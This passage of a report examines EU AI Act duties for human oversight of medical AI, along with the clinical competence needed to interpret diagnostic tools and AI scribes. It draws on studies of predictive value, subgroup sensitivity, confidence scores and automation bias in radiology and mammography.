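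Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws in two sections. Medical device law is in Section A, so providers and hospitals will have to follow the AI Act's high-risk rules as well as device law. Under Article 2(2), the only AI Act provisions that apply to high-risk products covered by the laws in Section B are Article 6(1) on classification, Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112.

If medical devices were moved to Section B, Articles 14 and 26 would therefore no longer apply to them. An AI diagnostic tool would still be classified as high-risk, but the AI Act would no longer require its provider to design it for oversight or the hospital to assign a competent overseer. Read literally, Article 2(2) would remove the literacy duty for that tool too. The literacy duty would still apply to other AI in the hospital, such as an AI scribe with no medical purpose.

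Legislators could put the lost requirements into device law. This would be fairly easy for Article 14, which concerns product design, because device law already regulates manufacturers. It would be harder for Article 26, which regulates the organisations that use the product. Article 26 is therefore the duty most at risk from the move, and it is also the most relevant to clinical training.

The industry argues that two overlapping sets of rules duplicate work without protecting patients. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* (Olbrechts, 2026), written for the trade association MedTech Europe, gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Olbrechts argues that a separate procedure for the AI component would add no meaningful check, because the manufacturer must already demonstrate clinical validity and monitor safety after sale. He proposes that device law take over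 the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including the section that contains Article 26, and that notified bodies assess AI risks together with the rest of the device.

This argument is reasonable for product assessment but much weaker for the duties of hospitals, because a notified body that certifies the software does not check who is on duty at night or whether that person may overrule it. Olbrechts also acknowledges a real risk that neither set of rules will clearly apply for a period, and notes that not every notified body has the expertise to assess AI.

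Patient advocates consider the gap more serious. Health Action International warned in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that AI devices would keep the high-risk label but lose any meaningful obligations attached to it. TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, made a similar objection in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), criticising an exit from the AI Act through the device reform. Testing organisations have a commercial interest in testing requirements, as manufacturers do in having fewer of them. That doesn't make either side wrong, but the advocates' warning follows more directly from the wording of Article 2(2).

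MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* reports that Parliament supported the move to Section B during the Omnibus negotiations, while the Council wanted to keep parallel duties. The Council prevailed, and negotiators agreed to keep medical technologies under the AI Act's high-risk requirements, according to *Euro Roundup EU lawmakers reach agreement on Critical Medicines Act* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

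As a concession to the industry, however, the compromise gave the Commission the power to limit AI Act requirements that product law already matches. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify how it will use this power. The power covers Article 14 but not Article 26, so the hospital's duty under Article 26 to assign a competent overseer is secure as long as devices stay in Section A.

The industry has since turned to the revision of device law itself. The European Commission (2025) proposed that revision on 16 December 2025, after an evaluation found that the current rules hinder innovation and affect the availability of devices. The proposal would also amend Annex I of the AI Act, as its full title in *Medical devices simplifying the rules* (2026) shows. The amendment would move medical devices to Section B, a change that the Omnibus negotiators later rejected.

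The revision is not yet law. Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. On 8 December 2026, ministers in the Council agreed on a compromise drafted by the Irish presidency, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026). The same day, the testing association TÜV-Verband warned in *Medizinprodukte* of lower safety requirements for AI. Medical devices remain in Section A until Parliament and the Council agree on a single text and it takes effect.

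### Responsibility without the means to check

A radiologist cannot inspect the model inside the head CT tool, find out what it learned from its training data or test it on a thousand scans between patients. If the law still treats the radiologist as the safeguard, the person with the least control over the software may take the blame when it fails, because the provider and the hospital can both point out that a human made the final decision.

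The wording of the Act answers part of this objection well. Articles 14 and 26 place no duty on an employed clinician. The provider must make oversight possible, and the hospital must supply the competence, training, authority and support. If a hospital assigns oversight to a radiologist who has forty scans waiting and no way to stop the tool, the hospital has breached Article 26(2). The person overseeing the tool must be able to judge its output in a particular case, which a radiologist with the images on the screen can usually do, but the Act does not require them to verify the model.

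That answer is less convincing for outputs that staff can't check. Suppose a nurse sees a high sepsis score for a patient who looks well. The score is meant to warn staff before the signs are obvious, so the patient's appearance doesn't show that it is wrong. Authority to override is of little use if the nurse has no grounds for deciding whether to use it. The hospital would have to provide more help, such as figures on how often high scores on that ward have proved correct and a doctor who will come and examine the patient. Such help fits naturally under "necessary support", but the Act does not spell it out.

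Under national law, a hospital's breach of Article 26 does not automatically clear the clinician in a negligence claim or before a professional regulator. A court may still ask what a careful radiologist would have seen on the scan. Records of staffing, training and reported faults matter to the clinician as well as the hospital, because they can show what the radiologist could realistically have done.

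For an AI medical device outside Annex III, the hospital's duty to give overseers authority and support begins only in August 2028. The duty may never apply to a tool that a private clinic already owns, and it could disappear if devices move to Section B. But clinicians already use these tools and can already face negligence claims. Without waiting for the law, a hospital can name an overseer for each shift, put that person's authority in writing and make sure that someone can switch the tool off.

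## What clinicians need to know and be able to do

A hospital can name an overseer for every shift, but that person may still misread the software. Courses on AI tend not to distinguish between three parts of competence. General knowledge covers what AI is, how it learns from data and how it goes wrong. Knowledge of one system covers what a particular product detects, where it is weak and what its marks mean. Performance is doing the task properly with that product, for a real patient, while others wait.

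A general AI course can teach an emergency physician to explain training data, bias and hallucination without covering the weaknesses of a particular tool. Suppose that at 3 a.m. this physician sees an 80-year-old who fell two weeks ago and has since become confused. The head CT tool does not flag the scan, there is no radiologist in the building, and the physician sends the patient home. The course never mentioned that such tools can find older bleeds less reliably than fresh ones. Knowing this would not have been enough, because the physician also had to remember it at that hour, connect it to the two-week-old fall and be willing to wake a radiologist.

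A randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, found a gap of this kind among 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but the physicians still did not catch the errors reliably.

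Palmieri and colleagues similarly distinguish AI literacy, a foundational understanding, from AI competency, the applied ability to use, evaluate and oversee AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *EU AI Act brings radiology AI oversight into daily practice* covers an opinion paper by Clemente García-Hidalgo, a doctor at a hospital in Murcia, Spain. He argues that radiologists may understand the concepts of scanner bias and performance drift without knowing how to check whether either affects the model in their own department. He would have staff demonstrate competence by auditing a model in use and documenting the audit. This test suits whoever leads on AI in a radiology department, but it would be excessive for a night-shift nurse.

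Most research measures something easier than whether clinicians would notice a wrong AI output. In *Artificial intelligence literacy and associated factors among gastroenterologists in China*, doctors rated their own readiness for AI, with a median score of 82 on a scale from 22 to 110, though the paper cautions against treating the scores as validated thresholds. *Artificial intelligence in nursing*, a review, describes a survey in which students who had taken an AI course scored 62.7 on a 12-item literacy scale and the others scored 57.3. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, found no validated instrument for measuring the skills of understanding, assessing and safely acting on AI output in healthcare. *Considering Clinician Competencies for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Tools* screened 3,476 records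 published up to May 2020 and found only four studies that measured clinicians' competence with an AI tool. A hospital that wants to know whether its staff can recognise a wrong output will have to watch them try, for instance in a simulation.

### What a mark means

Most of the other skills depend on interpretation, which starts with working out what the tool's output means. Outputs usually mean less than they appear to. For example, a mark on a head CT scan shows only that the score passed the threshold. It doesn't indicate how urgent the case is, or whether the patient has a fracture, a tumour or anything else the tool does not look for.

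A missing mark is harder to interpret, because the tool may not have analysed the scan at all. *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)* (Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool in an American remote-reading service for veterans that returned an error on 3,383 of 61,704 scans, or about 5.5%. Staff need to know what such a failure looks like on their own screens. If it looks the same as a negative result, a physician could assume the tool had cleared a scan that it never analysed.

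A clinician using a risk score has to ask what it predicts. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou cites a well-known older case in which care-planning software systematically underestimated the health needs of Black patients. The software predicted costs, and unequal access to care made costs a poor measure of need. Anyone who took the score as a measure of illness was misreading it, even if it predicted spending accurately.

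### How likely it is to be right

The next step is to work out a flag's predictive value from the tool's sensitivity and specificity and the local prevalence of bleeding:

predictive value of a flag = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The formula is easier to follow with patient counts. Suppose a tool with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity analyses 10,000 head CT scans from an emergency department, where 10% show bleeding, and another 10,000 from an outpatient clinic, where 1% do.

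| Per 10,000 scans | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with bleeding | 1,000 | 100 |
| True flags | 950 | 95 |
| False flags | 900 | 990 |
| All flags | 1,850 | 1,085 |
| **Share of flags that are true** | **51%** | **9%** |
| Missed bleeds | 50 | 5 |
| All unflagged scans | 8,150 | 8,915 |
| Share of unflagged scans with bleeding | 0.6% | 0.06% |

The software is the same in both columns. In the clinic, so many patients are healthy that the 10% of them the tool wrongly flags outnumber the true flags by about ten to one. A radiologist who moves from the emergency department to the clinic and trusts the tool's flags as much as before will trust them far too much.

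A flag that is wrong nine times out of ten is still useful, because it raises the chance of bleeding from 1% to 9%. That is a good reason to read the scan soon, but not to call a neurosurgeon. The chance of bleeding in unflagged scans in the clinic is low mainly because bleeding is rare there, and the tool still misses one bleed in twenty.

Prevalence can differ this much within a single emergency service. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*, 38.4% of patients with major trauma and 9.6% of those with minor trauma had bleeding. With the sensitivity and specificity in the example, about 86% of flags would be correct in the first group and 50% in the second.

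The example's specificity is somewhat pessimistic. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* pooled 51 studies and found 94.5% sensitivity and 95.3% specificity, which would make about 17% of flags correct at 1% prevalence. But pooled figures average over large differences between products. At a Stockholm emergency hospital, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three CE-marked tools on the same 3,902 head CT scans, of which 4.5% showed bleeding. Sensitivity was 61%, 64% and 90%, and the share of flags that were correct was 51%, 54% and 80%. The best tool had 99.0% specificity and the worst 97.2%, a small difference on a data sheet that meant 39 false flags for one and 105 for the other.

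In one study cited in *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, radiologists spent a median of 1 minute 14 seconds longer on scans that the software had wrongly flagged. The researchers thought this delay could outweigh the benefits where scan volume is high and bleeding is rare. The balance may be better where bleeding is common. Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues (2025), who pooled earlier studies in *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, report that the time to notify staff of a critical case fell from 75 to 32 minutes with AI.

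### From the average patient to this one

The physician usually knows something about the individual patient beyond the prevalence in the group. Suppose the history and examination suggest a 30% chance of bleeding. Of 1,000 patients like this, 300 have a bleed, and the tool in the example flags 285 of them along with 70 of the 700 who don't. A flag raises the chance of a bleed to 80%. Of the 645 patients without a flag, 15 still have a bleed, or about 2%. Many physicians would consider that risk too high to send someone home without a radiologist's reading.

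Even this is too optimistic for some patients, because sensitivity is itself an average. Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage*, checked a tool against radiologists' reports on 48,208 scans, using a language model to extract the findings. Overall sensitivity was 81.5%, well below the 93.6% reported when American regulators cleared the product, although specificity was higher than at clearance. The tool was much weaker on some kinds of bleeding:

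| Kind of bleeding | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Acute | 86.8% |
| Subacute | 69.2% |
| Chronic | 66.8% |
| Larger than 10 mm | 95.9% |
| Small | 75.2% |

A bleed from a fall two weeks earlier would generally be subacute. If the physician in the opening example had put the chance of bleeding at 30%, and a tool with 69% sensitivity for such bleeds had marked nothing, the chance would still have been about 13%. The absence of a mark is far more reassuring when the physician suspects a large, fresh bleed.

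Chavoshi and colleagues also found that performance varied with patients' demographics. Staff should ask for results by age, sex and other relevant characteristics, and check how many patients each result rests on. A tool may have good average results because it works well for the majority of patients. A subgroup of twelve patients is too small to show that the tool works equally well for that group.

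### Confidence scores

Some tools display a confidence score next to the result, but this is not necessarily the chance that the patient has the condition. In *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026) tested a Siemens prototype at the University Hospital of Würzburg. Its score combines how far the prediction is from the decision threshold with an estimate of the model's internal uncertainty, and runs from 50% (low confidence) to 100%. A score of 60% is therefore near the bottom of the scale. Next to a negative result, it means that the tool detected no bleeding, with low confidence, not that the patient has a 60% chance of bleeding.

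The researchers tried cut-offs between 55% and 100% and considered 60% the most useful. They counted scans below it as positive so that a person would review the cases the software was least certain about. This is a sensible use of such a score because it directs attention without settling the diagnosis.

Before relying on a confidence score, staff should find out whether it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of results with a score of 80% are right. A score that is calibrated in one hospital may not be in another. A model can also give a wrong result a high score when a patient is unlike any in its training data, and the score may not show that the case is unfamiliar.

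### What the system did not see

The head CT tool analyses the images but generally has no information about the patient's blood thinner, the fall, or the drowsiness that began after the scan. A clinician should be able to list the patient information that any given tool lacks, because those gaps are the most likely reasons to override it.

A tool's training data also limits where it can be relied on. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou describes dataset shift, in which a model is used on patients who differ significantly from those in its training data and its predictions become less accurate. The Siemens prototype was trained on about 28,000 CT series from six sites in the United States, Canada and India. It still reached 93.6% sensitivity and 96.2% specificity in Würzburg, so a foreign training set is not in itself a reason to distrust a tool. But the Würzburg study included only adults and only scans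 from the hospital's standard scanner, so its results don't show how well the prototype works on children or on scans from other machines, such as an older one in another building.

Each product also tends to make its own kinds of error. Järlevi and colleagues sorted the false marks in Stockholm by cause and found that 85 of the worst tool's 110 were on the falx, a fold of membrane between the halves of the brain, or on nearby venous sinuses. These are normal structures, and a radiologist who knows the pattern can check such a mark quickly. Another tool produced 17 false marks that the reviewers could not explain.

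### What the other evidence shows

Finally, the clinician compares the output with the images, earlier scans, the examination, laboratory results and what the nurse has noticed. The radiologist can check the marked area directly, but the emergency physician usually has to rely on the patient's condition and a telephone call.

When a radiologist and the tool disagree, either could be right. In Stockholm, at least one of the three tools flagged eight bleeds that two radiologists had both missed. A radiologist who disagrees with a mark therefore has reason to look again before dismissing it, particularly late in a shift. The radiologist should also know whether the emergency physician suspects bleeding only because of the mark, since that suspicion would add no evidence.

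### Errors in drafted notes

A language model that drafts clinical notes gives clinicians no mark to check and no predictive value to calculate, and errors can be easy to miss because the text reads well. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in clinical documentation, notes that AI drafts read fluently but may contain omissions and hallucinations serious enough to change a patient's treatment. *Beyond human ears* adds misinterpretation to these errors and points out that AI scribes can't record visible signs of distress because they work from sound alone.

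Some AI scribe errors are easier to spot than others. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language cardiology clinic where a scribe turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care). The clinic also caught a more dangerous error. After a patient talked about having cancer, the scribe wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in the cardiologist's note. The line was correct Dutch and medically plausible, so only someone who had been in the room would know that the cardiologist never gave that advice.

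Omissions are harder to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, all six scribes tested left something out at least once. A scribe can also copy an interpreter's mistakes into the note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* used simulated consultations containing 20 interpreter errors. One scribe carried over 11 of them and another carried over 12. Ten of the 20 were errors in interpreting what patients said, and one scribe carried over eight of these and the other all ten. A clinician who does not speak the patient's language may be unable to catch these errors by reading the note, and would have to confirm allergies, doses and symptoms with the patient through the interpreter.

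In the roll-out described in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians considered their scribe safe provided that someone examined every note before submission. A good way to examine a note is to recall the three or four facts that matter most for this patient and then look for each one in the draft, including every "no" and every dose. This works better than reading from top to bottom, which tests only whether the draft makes sense, and it nearly always does. Practice sessions can follow the structure of *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, in which 31 physicians checked 356 drafts for accidental inclusions, omissions, hallucinations and bias, and rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if uncorrected.

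### What the competence frameworks ask for

Several groups have proposed what staff should learn. They divide the subject differently, and they have less evidence than the detail in their proposals suggests.

Palmieri and colleagues propose the Modular and Stratified Healthcare AI Literacy Framework (M-SHALF). Everyone in the organisation takes a core module on basic concepts, risks, ethics and law. A hospital still moving from paper records may have to teach basic digital skills first. Staff then follow one of three tracks: one for healthcare professionals, one for administrative, legal and procurement staff, and one for IT and technical staff. Each track has indicators of competence. Clinicians take simulation-based assessments and document their overrides in patient records, procurement officers use checklists, and technical staff keep records of performance audits. These indicators are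 M-SHALF's main strength, though a documented override shows only that a clinician disagreed with the software, not that the clinician was right.

Kotter and colleagues, writing for the European Society of Radiology, recommend AI training in medical school, residency and continuing education, with regular refreshers so that radiologists don't lose skills they now use less often. They also want providers to supply model cards, short documents on how a model was developed and what its limits are. The statement largely leaves open what levels of literacy radiology staff need, but the society offers to lead the work of defining them.

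Bignami, Darhour and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*, suggest education for four profiles of intensive care staff based on what they already know, from experienced clinicians who know little about AI to new intensivists with a strong AI background and limited clinical experience. This usefully corrects M-SHALF, which would put these two groups in the same track. The experienced doctor may see that a recommendation doesn't suit the patient but not why the software made it, while the newcomer may have the opposite difficulty. Since Article 4 makes both existing knowledge and the context of use relevant, a programme needs to divide staff by both.

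*Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues, 2025) reviews 58 articles. The articles recommend digital skills such as statistics and error detection, human skills such as empathy and clinical judgement, and training in ethics. Some also recommend that physicians practise handling disagreements with an algorithm. The reviewers found the descriptions of these competencies "minimal and ambiguous", with little guidance on how to teach them. Their searches ended in September 2023, so the review largely predates the spread of AI scribes.

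| Framework | How it divides the subject | What it rests on | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-SHALF | By job: a core module and three tracks | About 20 publications and expert round tables | No; its authors plan pilots and call it "not yet a validated protocol" |
| European Society of Radiology | By career stage | Consensus of a working group of radiologists, approved by the society's board | No; it is a set of recommendations |
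| Intensive-care proposal | By prior clinical and AI knowledge | The authors' own proposal | No reported test |
| Schuitmaker and colleagues | By type of competency | A systematic review of 58 articles | Not applicable; it summarises views and did not assess their validity |

*Teaching AI for Radiology Applications* (Kitamura, Kline and colleagues, 2025) presents a syllabus that four professional societies recommend, but it is also based on consensus. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a 2026 review, reports little agreement between training programmes. A hospital can reasonably use these documents as checklists, but it can't cite any of them as proof that its staff will perform better.

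The list format is also disputed. *Cultivating adaptive expertise in critical care* (Teng, Tsuei and colleagues, 2026) argues that intensive-care education should move beyond fixed AI competencies towards the ability to adapt, because harm may come more from omissions, overconfident summaries and misframed trends than from wrong numbers. No list will anticipate every error, but adaptability is hard to teach a new nurse quickly, and a short list of tasks for one tool is a practical place to begin. *Bridging the AI-Literacy Gap in Health Care*, a study of health workers in Flanders, likewise concluded that training should differ by occupation and put hands-on use before theory.

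### Must clinicians understand how it works?

Some people conclude that AI needs no special training because clinicians already use many things whose workings they can't explain. Schuitmaker and colleagues report a version of this argument based on aspirin, which doctors prescribed successfully for a long time without understanding how it worked. According to this argument, uncertainty is normal in medicine, so requiring physicians to understand how an AI system works internally sets an unusually high standard.

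This is a convincing argument against teaching emergency staff about neural networks. A radiologist can use the head CT tool well without knowing how many layers its model has. But doctors who didn't know how aspirin worked still knew the dose, the expected effect and which patients should not take it. A nurse may know nothing about the optics of a pulse oximeter and still distrust a reading from a cold finger. The physician with the unmarked scan lacked the equivalent knowledge about AI, which is what the output means, how often it is wrong and for which patients.

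Unlike an aspirin tablet, AI software can change after an update. When Tombach and colleagues ran two versions of the Siemens prototype on the same 996 scans, the newer version found 88% of the bleeds instead of 78%, but the share of its flags that were right fell from 78% to 67%. A radiologist who had learned from experience how far to trust the older version would have had to relearn this for the newer one.

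In the same review, opponents of the argument instead compare medical AI to cars, which people drive without understanding the computers inside, assuming that everything will work. They consider such unexamined trust premature and dangerous in medical AI. Drivers do rely on other people's inspections, however, and clinicians could reasonably do the same if someone in the hospital actually checked the tool's local results. García-Hidalgo's audits would do this, but many hospitals lack databases that link AI outputs to patients' outcomes, and statistical expertise is concentrated in a few institutions.

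### Tasks for each role

The depth of training should depend on a person's tasks. M-SHALF's track for healthcare professionals is too broad to set that depth, since it includes both a radiologist who can inspect the images and a nurse who can't. Access to an AI tool also doesn't equip someone to do another role's work. In *Development and evaluation of a deep learning-assisted diagnostic support system*, five Japanese radiologic technologists interpreted 100 head CT scans with and without AI, and their performance improved significantly in only five of 30 comparisons. A radiographer can contribute more by making sure the software receives a usable image and by reporting odd results. *Towards an accessible, centralised, searchable database for AI courses in Europe* argues that imaging staff without AI education may be unable to recognise and monitor such errors.

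Managers also need the predictive-value calculation. Before buying a tool, a manager who knows the prevalence in the hospital can work out how many false flags it will produce each week, and can ask the vendor for its sensitivity to each type of bleed. The table applies these distinctions to the head CT tool.

| Role | Tasks the person must be able to perform | Knowledge the tasks require |
|---|---|---|
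| Radiologist | Search unmarked scans fully; check each mark against the images; look again before dismissing one; report repeated errors | Sensitivity by type and size of bleed; usual causes of false flags; meaning of any confidence score; changes after updates |
| Emergency physician | Combine the result with the patient's history and condition; obtain a radiologist's reading when suspicion remains; tell the radiologist what the images can't show | That a missing mark is no all-clear; how prevalence changes the value of a flag; which bleeds the tool often misses |
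| Nurse | Notice when the patient's condition conflicts with the output or the place in the queue; escalate without waiting for the software; record what happened | What the mark and the queue position mean; which changes in the patient the tool can't detect; whom to call at any hour |
| Radiographer | Use a suitable scanning protocol; recognise movement and other image faults; confirm that the tool has processed the scan; report unusual patterns | Which scanners, protocols and patients the tool suits; what a processing failure looks like |
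| Manager | Estimate true and false flags from local prevalence; question the provider's figures; arrange local checks; give staff time and authority to disagree with the tool | The tool's purpose and the evidence behind it; results in subgroups; who uses the output and when |

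## Over-reliance, under-reliance and the effect of training

A radiologist may know the weaknesses of the head CT tool and still accept a wrong result at the end of a long list. One possible reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output too readily, which Article 14 mentions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, says that researchers first described this bias in aviation.

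Over-reliance leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the clinician acts on a wrong output, for example by reporting a bleed because the tool marked a harmless calcification. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the software gave no warning, for example by sending home a patient with a bleed that the tool missed. Errors of omission are harder to notice because no warning appears on the screen.

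Under-reliance means giving an output less weight than it deserves. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. Appropriate reliance means following an output when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong.

| | Clinician follows the output | Clinician departs from the output |
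|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance: the radiologist confirms a bleed that the tool marked | Under-reliance: the radiologist dismisses a mark on a small but real bleed |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance: the physician discharges a patient because the tool missed a bleed | Appropriate reliance: the radiologist reports a bleed that the tool missed |

During a shift, staff do not know for certain whether the AI is right, so a course that only makes them more suspicious will lead them to reject more correct outputs as well as more wrong ones. To reduce errors, the course has to help them distinguish the two.

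AI can also improve accuracy overall even when people over-rely on it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-rays, students' accuracy rose by 13.0 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 9.6 points after incorrect feedback. On those figures, the AI would have to be wrong in more than half of cases to make the students less accurate overall. Even with that overall benefit, students could miss fractures they would have found without the AI.

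### When agreeing with a wrong output is not bias

Suppose the head CT tool misses a tiny bleed and the radiologist reports the scan as clear. The radiologist agreed with a wrong output, but may have searched the scan thoroughly and would have missed the bleed even without the tool. Automation bias means the output changed the decision or cut the search short. To show this, a researcher has to know what clinicians would have done on the same case without AI.

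Following a wrong output can also be reasonable. If a physician puts the chance of a bleed at 30% and the tool flags the scan, the chance rises to about 80% in the earlier example. Calling the radiologist is then the right decision, even if the scan turns out to be normal.

A less obvious problem is false confirmation, in which the clinician makes a mistake first and the AI agrees with it. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) uses this term and cites research by Rosenbacke and colleagues estimating that it happens in 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the AI are. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, a clinician who is wrong in 20% of cases and an AI that is wrong in 25% would both be wrong in 5% if their errors were unrelated. The share is higher if the same cases are difficult for both.

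Clinicians are commonly advised to form an opinion before looking at the AI output. This can stop the output from leading them, but it doesn't help with false confirmation, when the clinician and the AI make the same mistake. Their agreement may even remove the doubt that would have prompted a second look.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. For the first ten, the system always suggested the correct category, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. It then suggested the wrong category for 12 of the remaining 40.

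| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers invented the AI suggestions, and 30% of them were wrong, far more than a hospital should expect from a working product. Diagnostic Imaging noted that the study also did not compare the results with readings done without AI. The radiologists might have misread some of the 12 mammograms anyway, so the experiment shows that experienced people can follow bad advice, but not how often they would in a clinic.

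People follow bad advice from humans as well as from machines. Sánchez describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which the same wrong advice impaired physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. A junior doctor may therefore need much the same skill to question a consultant's mistaken opinion as to question mistaken advice from software.

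Another experiment, by Jabbour and colleagues, tested whether explaining AI predictions would help clinicians. According to The Hospitalist, clinicians in 13 American states assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with a standard model and its explanations but fell by 11.3 points with a systematically biased model, a loss that explanations did not reverse.

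This happened even though the explanations revealed the bias. They showed that the model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Perhaps the clinicians did not know how to use this information, or perhaps the explanations were too poor to be usable. We can't tell which from the experiment, but a hospital should not assume that displaying the AI's reasoning will expose its mistakes.

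A newer study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), includes the comparison that the mammography experiment lacked. It tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, as they assessed 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On 14 cancers that the tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

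The readers missed about 29% of these cancers unaided and 61% with the tool. Roughly half of their misses with AI would probably have happened anyway, and the tool seems to have caused the rest, which are errors of omission. When reading these cases with AI, they fixed their gaze on the images 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, a drop few people would notice in themselves.

False marks had the opposite effect. On 14 cancer-free mammograms that the tool had marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. The tool printed a suspicion score beside each mark, and low scores may have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on it without AI, but only two did so with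 AI.

The sample was small, and 23% of the cases were cancers that the tool had missed, a far higher share than in ordinary screening. The unaided reading always came first, so something other than the AI may also have changed between the two sessions.

Evidence from real care is more mixed. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, researchers looked for signs that physicians had simply adopted a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians without it. This suggests that physicians weren't simply copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show that they would have caught a serious error.

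*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, cites an older study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

### The cost of too little trust

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper first released in 2023, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found the opposite tendency. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with or without AI predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five senior specialists. Yet its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, while the clinical history did.

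The radiologists had not ignored the AI, since their estimates moved towards its predictions. But on average they gave the predictions too little weight, which the economists call automation neglect. A simplified version of the idea uses the odds of disease, meaning the chance that a patient has it divided by the chance that the patient does not:

odds after a flag = odds before × (sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity))^w

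Here w is the weight that the clinician gives to the flag. A weight of 1 is correct if the flag is independent of what the clinician already knows. For the tool in the earlier example, the fraction is 0.95 ÷ 0.10, or 9.5. A physician who starts with a 30% suspicion of bleeding would arrive at these estimates:

| Weight given to the flag | Estimated chance of bleeding | Type of reliance |
|---|---|---|
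| 0.5 | 57% | Under-reliance |
| 1 | 80% | Appropriate reliance |
| 1.5 | 93% | Over-reliance |

The radiologists also mistakenly treated their own impression and the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although both come largely from the same image. If a radiologist suspects a bleed because of a bright spot and the tool marks that spot, the calculation above counts the spot twice. Agarwal and colleagues show that under-weighting alone would still leave people better off with AI than without it, but double counting can make them worse off.

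AI assistance improved radiologists' accuracy when the model was highly confident and reduced it when the model was uncertain. It also improved accuracy for radiologists who were unsure and reduced it for those who were confident. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to assign a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist using AI. They add that many more patients would benefit from the combination if radiologists weighed the evidence correctly, which suggests that training could help. The study did not test a training course, and its AI was a 2019 model.

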